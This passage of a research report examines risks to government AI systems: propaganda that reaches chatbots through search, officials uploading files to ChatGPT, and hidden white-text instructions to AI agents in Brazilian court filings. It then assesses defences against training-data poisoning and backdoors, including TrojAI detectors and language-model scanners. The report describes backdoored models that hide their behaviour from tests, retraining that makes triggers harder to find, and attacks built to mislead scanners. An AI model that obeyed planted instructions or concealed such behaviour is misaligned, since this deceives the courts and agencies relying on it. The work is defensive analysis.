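Most of the traceable cases in these audits point to live search, though public discussion often treats the audits as evidence of poisoned training data. In the NewsGuard audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. Two weeks is too short for a vendor to collect the article, train a model on it and release the model. Similarly, when GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media reports from 19 July 2026 and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

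In cases like these, the open web acts as the retrieval store, and a search engine selects the pages the model reads. Sadeghi and Blachez's full report cites Viginum's finding that the Pravda network uses search engine optimisation to move its pages up the search results. That would make its articles more likely to reach a chatbot that searches the web, even if no vendor has trained a model on them.

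The case that these articles affect models through training is mostly theoretical. If each of the 3.6 million articles contained 500 tokens, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token training set. The real share is probably lower, because crawlers miss pages and vendors usually delete duplicates, which are common in a network of copied articles. In laboratory experiments, slanted text shifted models' preferences at shares below 0.016%, although later training removed much of the effect.

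A direct test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with its search function switched off. If it still repeated the false claim, the claim would have to come from the model itself, though the model might have learned it from Russian state media rather than from the network that copied them. Neither Sadeghi and Blachez nor Maristany de las Casas reported such a comparison.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) examined four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a vendor's search service. Developers had fine-tuned all four from the same base model for different language communities. On ten contested wartime narratives, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. A model's origin or intended audience is thus a poor guide to how it handles propaganda.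 The experiment does not link the differences to the Pravda network.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They knew of no earlier model built with such a filter. Other vendors may have used one without saying so, but an agency has no reason to assume that they did.

### What this means for agencies that use commercial chatbots

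GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving staff access to commercial AI models, is exposed in both ways. The models retain what they learned from the vendors' data, and any tool on the platform that searches the web can also retrieve pages published the same day. Secure hosting can keep staff's questions from leaking, but it does not change what a model learned or check the pages that a search returns. None of these audits tested GenAI.mil, so their percentages are not estimates of its error rate.

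Defence staff may be more likely than the general public to ask about topics that are data voids. An analyst might need to know who controls a small village, or whether a strike killed officers at a particular base, before any independent reporter has got there. Foreign propagandists have little interest in most questions put to the benefits chatbot, but an obscure local rule can also be a data void, and a single misleading page about it could be the top search result.

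An agency can switch off web search for tasks that don't need it, or limit the search to approved sources. Neither step addresses false claims learned in training, but that problem is less well documented. Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not fall measurably, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

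One likely reason is that the same claims appear elsewhere. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained reviewers check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of blocked domains missed most of the supporting documents because mainstream sites also carried such content. Software that read the text did better, but the best language model scored only 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. The smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it.

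Agencies can also run their own audits, using the questions their staff ask chatbots. The published audits suggest asking each question neutrally and in a leading form, and recording separately whether the chatbot mentioned, doubted or endorsed a false claim. One try per question is not enough, because the answers can vary. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the responses ranged from a report of no evidence that Russia had taken the village to a statement as fact that it had.

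## Recorded incidents in government, in both directions

The chatbot audits tested commercial products with questions the auditors chose. Incident records show what has happened to public bodies, at least when someone noticed and disclosed it. In the best-documented leaks through AI, officials uploaded files to ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. Lawyers carried out the best-documented inbound attacks by hiding instructions for AI systems in court filings.

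### Officials who uploaded files to ChatGPT

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' details to ChatGPT. The applicants had applied to the agency's programme to buy back, rebuild or raise homes in an area that flooded in 2022. NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* puts the number of people affected at 2,031. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth, sensitive health information and some comments on people's finances, but no bank details or passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers.

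The agency disclosed the upload in October 2025, more than six months after it happened. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported a first estimate of up to 3,000 people affected, which forensic analysts later lowered. The spreadsheet's row count, over 12,000, overstated the number of victims because each person had about six rows. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, called the uploader a former contractor, but its later account refers to a former temporary staff member. Neither statement explains how the agency discovered the upload.

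The agency reported the breach to the state's Privacy Commissioner, wrote to the people affected and had specialists monitor the internet for the data. The specialists found no evidence that anyone outside had obtained it. An independent review recommended clearer policies and decision-making, and more regular checks of data security. The agency has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its grants software. The download limit also guards against the use of tools that the agency hasn't blocked, because staff can't upload a spreadsheet they can't export.

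The second case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US government networks. According to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, unnamed officials told the news site Politico that he had uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off automated alerts, and in August senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government infrastructure. The department has not published the outcome.

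A CISA spokeswoman confirmed part of this account, saying that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, with departmental controls in place. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* also reports that he had a temporary exception to the agency's block on the chatbot. The claim that he uploaded sensitive documents comes from the unnamed officials.

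Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 to ask for every uploaded document, an unredacted copy of the review, and an answer on whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files (Grassley, 2026). If an automated alert only notifies the security team, the file may already be on the vendor's servers by the time someone reads the alert, and the agency would then have to ask the vendor to remove it.

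There is no public evidence in either case that an outsider read the material. The agencies still lost confidentiality in the legal sense, because the files went to a company not authorized to receive them.

### Hidden instructions in Brazilian court filings

Courts receive documents from people with a strong interest in the outcome, and some now use AI to sort or summarise those documents. Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* (2026) cites a survey that found 60% of Brazilian courts used some form of AI in 2025. The courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, which gives them a strong reason to automate.

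In May 2026, the state court of São Paulo found white text on a white background in a petition against a bank. The hidden text instructed any AI agent reading the petition to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. According to Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026), the court linked several such filings, all built on a standard template, to one lawyer. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) describes later cases, including two at Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court.

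| Court | Hidden instruction | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state court | Grant legal aid and urgent relief, summon the defendant | Judges' supervised use of AI tools | Requests rejected, fine of ten minimum wages, referral to prosecutors |
| Labour court in Parauapebas | Contest the petition superficially, leave its documents unchallenged | Galileu, an AI tool built by another labour court | Fine of R$84,200, 30-day suspension of two lawyers |
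| State court in Ibirité | Always summarise in favour of the claimant and against the bank | The bank's law firm | Fine of R$8,100 |
| Supreme Federal Court, first case | Allow the appeal | Not reported | Fine of two minimum wages |
| Supreme Federal Court, second case | Deny all GPT commands | The court's own AI security module | Fine of R$5,000 |

These were cases of indirect prompt injection in real filings, whereas no attacker is known to have used EchoLeak.

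Some of the lawyers deny that they meant to deceive a court. The one in Ibirité called the text an accidental "technical residue", although it appeared on all 20 pages of his appeal. The two in Parauapebas said they wanted to protect their client from AI. But the lawyer in the first Supreme Federal Court case admitted the tactic and said he acted out of "anguish" (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*).

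The intended target of the Parauapebas petition is also uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition* (2026) records it as a reported attempt to manipulate Galileu. But the instruction was about contesting the petition, which a judge does not do. It makes more sense if the lawyers expected the defendant's lawyer to draft a reply with AI, and a court's tool may have read it too.

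Public bodies can also be the source of such text. In September 2026, a panel of the Superior Court of Justice, which ranks just below the Supreme Federal Court, fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case. The fine was for an appeal, signed by the municipality's attorney, that contained a command hidden in white type.

None of the reported instructions is known to have changed a ruling. Brazilian rules require human review and forbid fully automated judicial decisions, and the justice in charge of the first Supreme Federal Court case denied using AI for his votes. This is only partly reassuring, because an instruction that worked would probably have drawn less attention than one that failed. The São Paulo petition dates from 2025, so the text was in the court's files for at least four months before anyone reported it.

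Dierle Nunes, a law professor who warned of such attacks in mid-2025, calls the known cases the "tip of the iceberg", but he has no count of the hidden ones, and nobody else has published one. The reports came close together: the Parauapebas case early in May, São Paulo's and an internal investigation at the Superior Court of Justice around 20 May, and Ibirité's on 29 May. The São Paulo petition was already months old, which suggests that courts found more cases because they had begun to look, rather than because lawyers had started using the trick all at once. By July, a technical note from the National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026), which oversees Brazil's courts, described the risk as no longer merely hypothetical.

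### No confirmed poisoning of a government model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training data of a government AI system. Several official reports and databases cover related subjects, and their headlines can give the impression that such a case exists.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a technology assessment titled *AI and Cybersecurity*. Its summary describes two incidents, both attacks carried out with AI. In one, the attacker used several AI agents to test malware against security products. In the other, an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices protected only by weak passwords. GAO set out to study how AI helps attackers and defenders, so its choice of examples is weak evidence of how often anyone corrupts an agency's models.

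The same distinction applies to the attacks on governments in late 2026. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that intruders apparently using AI tools breached the Canadian foreign ministry's system for export permits. It also covers AI-assisted attacks that took some British welfare and pension services offline and led the European Commission to shut down several applications. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* adds that the Canadian breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, a far larger exposure than the New South Wales spreadsheet. These incidents count as neither inbound nor outbound threats as defined here, because AI was the intruders' tool and no agency's AI system is known to have taken in bad data or leaked anything.

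OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) comes closer. This entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor describes a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large AI models. The monitor classes it as an incident, not just a hazard, and lists government among those affected. However, the summary, which an AI system wrote, names no agency, model or decision that the trade corrupted.

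PromptRiskDB's *Case studies*, a collection of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 poisoning incident at VirusTotal, a commercial service to which anyone can submit suspicious files. The collection also lists Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains, but as an exercise. The Pravda network may have been trying to influence the commercial models that agencies use, but no one has shown that it changed a government system.

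The lack of confirmed cases has two possible explanations. Poisoning of government systems may be rare, or it may happen without anyone noticing.

Training-data poisoning is likely to be rare, because agencies that buy their large models have few training sets of their own to attack, and attackers have easier methods. They can use a stolen password or, like the Brazilian lawyers, add a line of white text to a petition, which requires only the ability to file one.

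It is equally reasonable to expect agencies to miss poisoning, because a backdoored model can pass accuracy tests. A wrong decision caused by poisoned data may also look like a clerk's mistake, which staff would correct without looking for an attacker.

If k poisonings have happened, and each has the same independent chance d of being detected, confirmed and made public, then the chance that none has become public is (1 − d)ᵏ.

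| Chance that one poisoning becomes public | Chance of no public case after 5 poisonings | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |

If half of all poisonings became public, the lack of recorded cases would be strong evidence that there have been very few. If only one in 50 did, the record would probably still be empty after 20 poisonings. Nobody has measured this share, d, for government systems. The laboratory results on backdoors suggest that it is low, at least for a careful attacker, so the lack of recorded cases is better evidence against crude attacks than against targeted ones.

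### Robodebt: a false fortnight from a true year

The largest documented harms to citizens from bad data in automated government decisions involved no attacker. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's fraud-detection system MiDAS applied formulas that people had written and did not use machine learning. They still show what false inputs can do once an agency acts on them automatically.

Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If the person did not reply or could not find the evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

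Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives a benefit of A$530 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified version of the income test, the first A$100 of fortnightly income has no effect, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. While she was unemployed she earned nothing, so she was entitled to the full amount. The software calculates:

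- Annual income: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- Average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, because her reports were correct. The tax record was also correct, and no one had altered it. The false figure was the A$1,000, which the software generated and then counted as her income in fortnights when she had none. Encryption and access controls would not have prevented this error, but comparing the figure with a few payslips would have revealed it.

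Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady part-time job, so a test on such people would have found nothing wrong. But many people claim benefits when their earnings fall. Averaging then assigns some of the income from the fortnights they worked to the fortnights they claimed, which tends to create debts for the people the scheme was most likely to check.

In November 2019, after the Robodebt scheme had run for more than four years, the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on income averaging had no valid basis. In May 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

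### MiDAS: fraud findings that were 93% wrong

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system could classify the claim as fraudulent without any employee reviewing it. The penalty was four times the benefits in question, on top of repayment.

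MiDAS also spread income evenly over time, much as Robodebt did. Employers reported wages by the quarter, which has 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost his job, MiDAS would assign him about $462 for every week, including the seven when he had no work. His truthful claim for those weeks would then look like an attempt to hide wages.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that 20,965, or 93%, did not involve fraud. It later extended the review to 40,195 automated findings and put the error rate at 85%. Among another 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, so having an employee involved was not enough to make the findings reliable. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference between their error rates does not exactly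 measure the effect of human review.

These rates are percentages of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims. They matter for AI systems because agencies often train fraud classifiers on past findings. If the first batch of 22,427 had gone into a training set, 93% of the fraud labels from that batch would have been false. The theoretical attackers described earlier could poison only 1% or 3% of the data. An agency's own software can produce far more false labels than that, and reviewers checking the training set for signs of an intruder would find none.

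### Why leaks dominate the record

A leak of personal data can trigger legal reporting requirements. New South Wales requires agencies to report serious breaches to the Privacy Commissioner and notify the people affected. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Journalists and researchers can then use these notices to find the date, the number of victims and the name of the agency.

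The law covers some corruption of data. The European definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration, and US law defines a federal security incident as one that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. An intruder's edits to stored claims would meet either definition. It is much less clear that anyone would have to report a false sentence about income limits planted in a web page that the benefits chatbot retrieves, because the page contains no personal data and no one broke into a system to change it. The same is true of poisoned examples in a vendor's training set.

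Even where a duty exists, it begins only when someone realises what has happened. Monitoring software can recognise a file marked "for official use only", as it reportedly did at CISA, but a false document has no such marking. If the document misleads ten caseworkers, the agency may receive ten separate appeals and correct each decision as an ordinary mistake.

Robodebt and MiDAS became public scandals through complaints, press reports and lawsuits, after thousands of people had received demands for money they did not owe. A targeted attack that altered a few dozen decisions might never produce enough complaints for anyone to see a pattern, and it would produce none if the altered decisions benefited the attacker's friends.

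The record of leaks is incomplete too, though probably less so, since at least some leaks trigger both an alarm and a duty to report. The public learned of the CISA uploads about six months later because officials talked to a reporter. Contracting documents may contain too little personal data for any privacy law to require the agency to tell anyone outside government. A caseworker who types a claimant's history into a chatbot on a private phone sets off no alert.

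Agencies can correct part of this imbalance themselves. After the hidden commands came to light, the presidency of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ordered staff to certify every attempt in the case file, which creates an official record even if the attempt fails and exposes no personal data.

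## Tests of technical defences against poisoning

An agency can't rely on incidents to reveal poisoned data, so it needs defences that work before anyone suspects an attack. The earliest defence is to remove suspicious records before training.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters remove outliers, but as explained earlier, an attacker can keep false records just inside the limit.

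A more refined filter uses what poisoned records have in common. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and examines the list of numbers that represents each record inside the model. If the model has learned a trigger, the lists for records that contain it tend to shift in the same direction. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which the lists vary most and removes the records furthest along it. Researchers call the trigger's trace in these numbers a spectral signature.

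The trace gets weaker as the poisoned share shrinks. Suppose that honest records have a variance of 1 in the trigger's direction, and that the trigger moves a record by d standard deviations. If ε is the poisoned share, the variance in that direction becomes

1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

The table uses d = 10, which is a strong trigger.

| Poisoned records | Share | Variance in the trigger's direction |
|---|---|---|
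| 90 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 40 of 10,000 claims | 0.4% | 1.4 |
| 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining experiment | 0.00016% | 1.0002 |

Honest records also vary in other directions, for example because self-employed claimants differ from employees. A variance of 1.4 might not stand out against these differences, and one of 1.0002 almost certainly would not. This kind of filter therefore suits an agency's own fine-tuning set better than a vendor's web text.

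*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the method on models that process code. Its nine scenarios combine three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%) with three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code, a piece that varies at random, and one adapted to the surrounding code. Even the lowest rate is more than 6,000 times that of the 250 documents, so these scenarios provide little evidence about web-scale poisoning. Models trained on the poisoned data scored better on test data that contained the poison, and the best-hidden triggers produced the highest scores. A developer who compared models on such a test could prefer a backdoored one.

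Filters have also failed on preference data, which is used to teach a model which of two answers is better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of this data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection did not stop the attack.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

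A certified defence can work without identifying the poisoned records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part from its content alone, so an added record changes only the part it joins. The models then vote on each new case, and the answer with the most votes is chosen.

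Suppose the benefits agency trains 50 fraud models in this way, and 35 of them classify a claim as legitimate while 15 classify it as fraudulent. The gap is 20 votes. A poisoned record enters only one part, so it can spoil only one model. At worst, that model switches sides, which takes a vote from the winner, gives it to the loser and closes the gap by two. After nine poisoned records, the vote is still 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie, so the agency can rely on nine. If ties go to the runner-up, the general rule is

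safe number of records = (winning votes − runner-up votes − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

An agency would use the rule in reverse, starting from the vote. If the vote is 35 to 15 and the agency believes that attackers added no more than nine records, it can conclude that models trained on clean data would have reached the same decision. That decision may still be wrong for other reasons. Altering an existing record counts as two of the nine, because the change removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

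According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections: handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column shows how many records could be added or removed while the vote stayed correct and certified for half of the test images.

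| Images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | Fewer than half of images correct |

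On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 1,000 parts instead of 50 lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. It also weakened the protection, because poorly trained models disagree more, which narrows the voting margin. Digits are easy enough to recognise that the combined vote of models trained on 50 images each can still be correct despite hundreds of poisoned records.

Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can falsify labels but not images. Each model learns from every image but is given the labels in only one part of the data. With 50 parts, this version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91%, 21 points higher than when the images were split too. The two versions used different networks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by splitting the images. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was still 89%, and the classifications of half of the images withstood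 392 false labels. This version would suit an agency that trusts its claim records but worries that a corrupt investigator could falsify the labels.

To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned records, the number that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, the training data would have to be split into more than 500 parts even if every model agreed, because 250 switched votes would turn 500 to 0 into a tie. If the models split 70% to 30%, as in the example, it would take more than 1,250 parts, which would leave about eight of the agency's 10,000 claims for each model. A vendor would have to train hundreds of foundation models, each on a small part of the text, and find a way to count votes when the answers are free text.

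Later versions improve on these results without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several models in a structured way, so that every model has more training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting defences already come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if its unproven conjecture is right, though that factor can still be large in practice.

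An agency could strengthen this defence by assigning records to parts by supplier. If every record from one employer went into the same part, a dishonest employer could spoil only one model, however many records it sent. This would work only if the agency could verify each record's source.

### TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

An agency that buys a trained model has no training data to filter or split. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors, which it calls Trojans, in finished models. NIST and its partners trained large numbers of models with and without backdoors. They gave the research teams a training set of models labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the test models on NIST's servers. The early training sets contained many models,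 but some later ones contained only one clean and one backdoored model. The teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours.

Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast but usually has to be trained on many examples of clean and backdoored models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input pattern that would make the model switch to a particular wrong answer. It takes much more computation but can produce a candidate trigger as evidence, and was arguably the more successful method.

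The programme scored detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the best result from the trigger-inversion teams in some of the rounds.

| Round | Task of the tested models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
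| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Acting in a simulated environment | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Recognising traffic from hackers' control servers | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 1.00 |

A detector's AUC is different from its detection rate, the share of backdoored models it catches. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would catch about 63% of backdoored ones. Among 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would flag about six backdoored models and about 50 clean ones.

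Detectors often did much worse on unfamiliar models. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Many performed poorly, and none of the December detectors worked well on the February models. One team's February detectors did better, with good results on the August models and reasonable results on the December models.

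Results for weight analysis were just as uneven. One detector, which looked for a simple dividing line between the weights of clean and backdoored models, reached an AUC of 0.96 on the object-finding models of August 2022. On another set of object-finding models six months later, the same type of detector scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the best of the other detectors scored 0.93. An agency therefore cannot assume from one good result that a detector will work on other models.

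False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model that has seen cows only on grass may associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit this without planting a backdoor. Such an alarm alerts a buyer to a real weakness but does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

Large models that perform simple tasks were especially hard to check for backdoors, because a backdoor can use the many parameters that the task does not need. An agency that uses a large language model to sort letters into two piles faces this problem.

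### Scanners for language models

The perfect scores in TrojAI's language-model round came from favourable conditions. NIST had created the backdoored models by fine-tuning public ones, so the changes were easier to find than in models trained from scratch. The triggers were fixed phrases, and each had to work more than 95% of the time.

BAIT, a scanner by a team from Purdue University and elsewhere, was one of the detectors with a perfect score. It searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to give the rest of that sentence a high probability once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word after a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that stays unusually probable at every step. In tests on 125 language models, it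 had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work. It depends on a fixed output, so it is much less suited to a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish or answer in German.

Less reliable backdoors can be harder to detect. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the four top-scoring detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few to give exact figures, and the effect was small in an earlier round on question answering, where weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a fraudster who can submit many claims might accept a backdoor that works half the time if the scanner misses it.

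Microsoft's 2026 scanner for open-weight models, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these strings by how they change the model's output and its attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the text). The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

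Thirteen clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, another scanner from a Microsoft researcher. It labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An agency that acted only on the "backdoored" label would have missed one of the five altered models and had no false alarms. If it had also investigated "suspicious" models, it would have had to investigate all 22. The scanner was developed using these same models, so it could perform worse on new ones.

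*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that uses only a model's weights. The scan recovered part of the trigger phrase from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the scan. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights, but other candidates ranked above it overall. An attacker who knows how a scanner picks its top candidate can therefore train a model to mislead the scanner.

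Most of these scanners look for one fixed string, but some backdoors don't have one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or several short strings scattered through a conversation. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which a subject, such as computer science, triggers the behaviour. For some networks, the cryptographic theorems described earlier rule out any efficient test for a carefully built backdoor.

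Developers can also monitor a model while it runs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether a backdoor is active. On 40 TrojAI language models, probes had a typical AUC of 0.99. They were almost perfect when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger, but averaged 0.87 when it could appear anywhere later. The researchers trained these probes on examples containing the known trigger, which an agency would not have. Other probes have detected backdoors without such examples, with an AUC above 0.99, but only in models built for controlled experiments.

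### Retraining to remove a backdoor

Discarding a large model is expensive, so developers would rather repair one that fails a scan. The simplest repair is further training on clean data. In the experiments described earlier, this worked well when the new examples directly contradicted the hidden behaviour, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples.

Some defences try to remove a backdoor from a trained model. Selective Amnesia, developed within TrojAI, first retrains the model on clean records with random labels to erase both its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled records to restore the normal task. Pruning instead removes the neurons that matter least on ordinary inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.

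TrojAI scored these repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal performance kept

A method that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 40% and lowers a benchmark score from 60 to 54 has a fidelity of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry in the round for language models scored 0.52. That score may overstate how well the method works, because Reese and colleagues set the first factor to 1 for clean models, which have no backdoor to remove. A method that changes nothing would score 0.4 in a batch where 40% of the models are clean.

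Retraining can also make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which developers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour no longer appeared in tests but remained in the model. A newer method disturbs the model's internal numbers during training instead of its prompts. In tests, it has removed backdoors more effectively without defenders needing to know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, and say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

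If an agency kept a version of the model or dataset from before the tampering, restoring it is usually the safer remedy.

### Screening documents and prompts

Retrieval systems need their own checks. In the laboratory attacks described earlier, filters for duplicates and improbable text missed most planted passages. Reranking stopped older attacks but failed against an attack designed to get past it.

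*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several commercial prompt scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images, using 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts for each type of trigger. Two classifiers built to spot injected instructions detected almost nothing, because they look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and the triggers were subtle changes of wording. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters had replaced ordinary letters, but no scanner reliably caught an inserted word. The test used prompts, not retrieved documents, but a plausible false sentence about an income limit would probably also pass an instruction filter, because it contains no such phrases.

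One of the scanners looked for invisible characters, so it would miss the white text in the Brazilian petitions, which was made up of ordinary letters. An agency could find such text by comparing what its software extracts from a file with what text-recognition software reads from an image of the page. This check would not detect false statements in visible text.

Screening also creates work. If an agency receives 10,000 letters a day and its scanner wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to check about 100 genuine letters every day.

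Voting can help here too. The software could have the model answer separately from each of the five passages, rather than from all five at once, and count the answers as votes. This fails if an attacker's texts fill all five places, as they nearly always did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. But if the software accepts only one passage from each outside source, a single claimant's letters can change no more than one vote. The agency would pay for five answers to every question, and the method works only if several genuine documents state the same rule.

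### What a buyer can do without the weights or the training data

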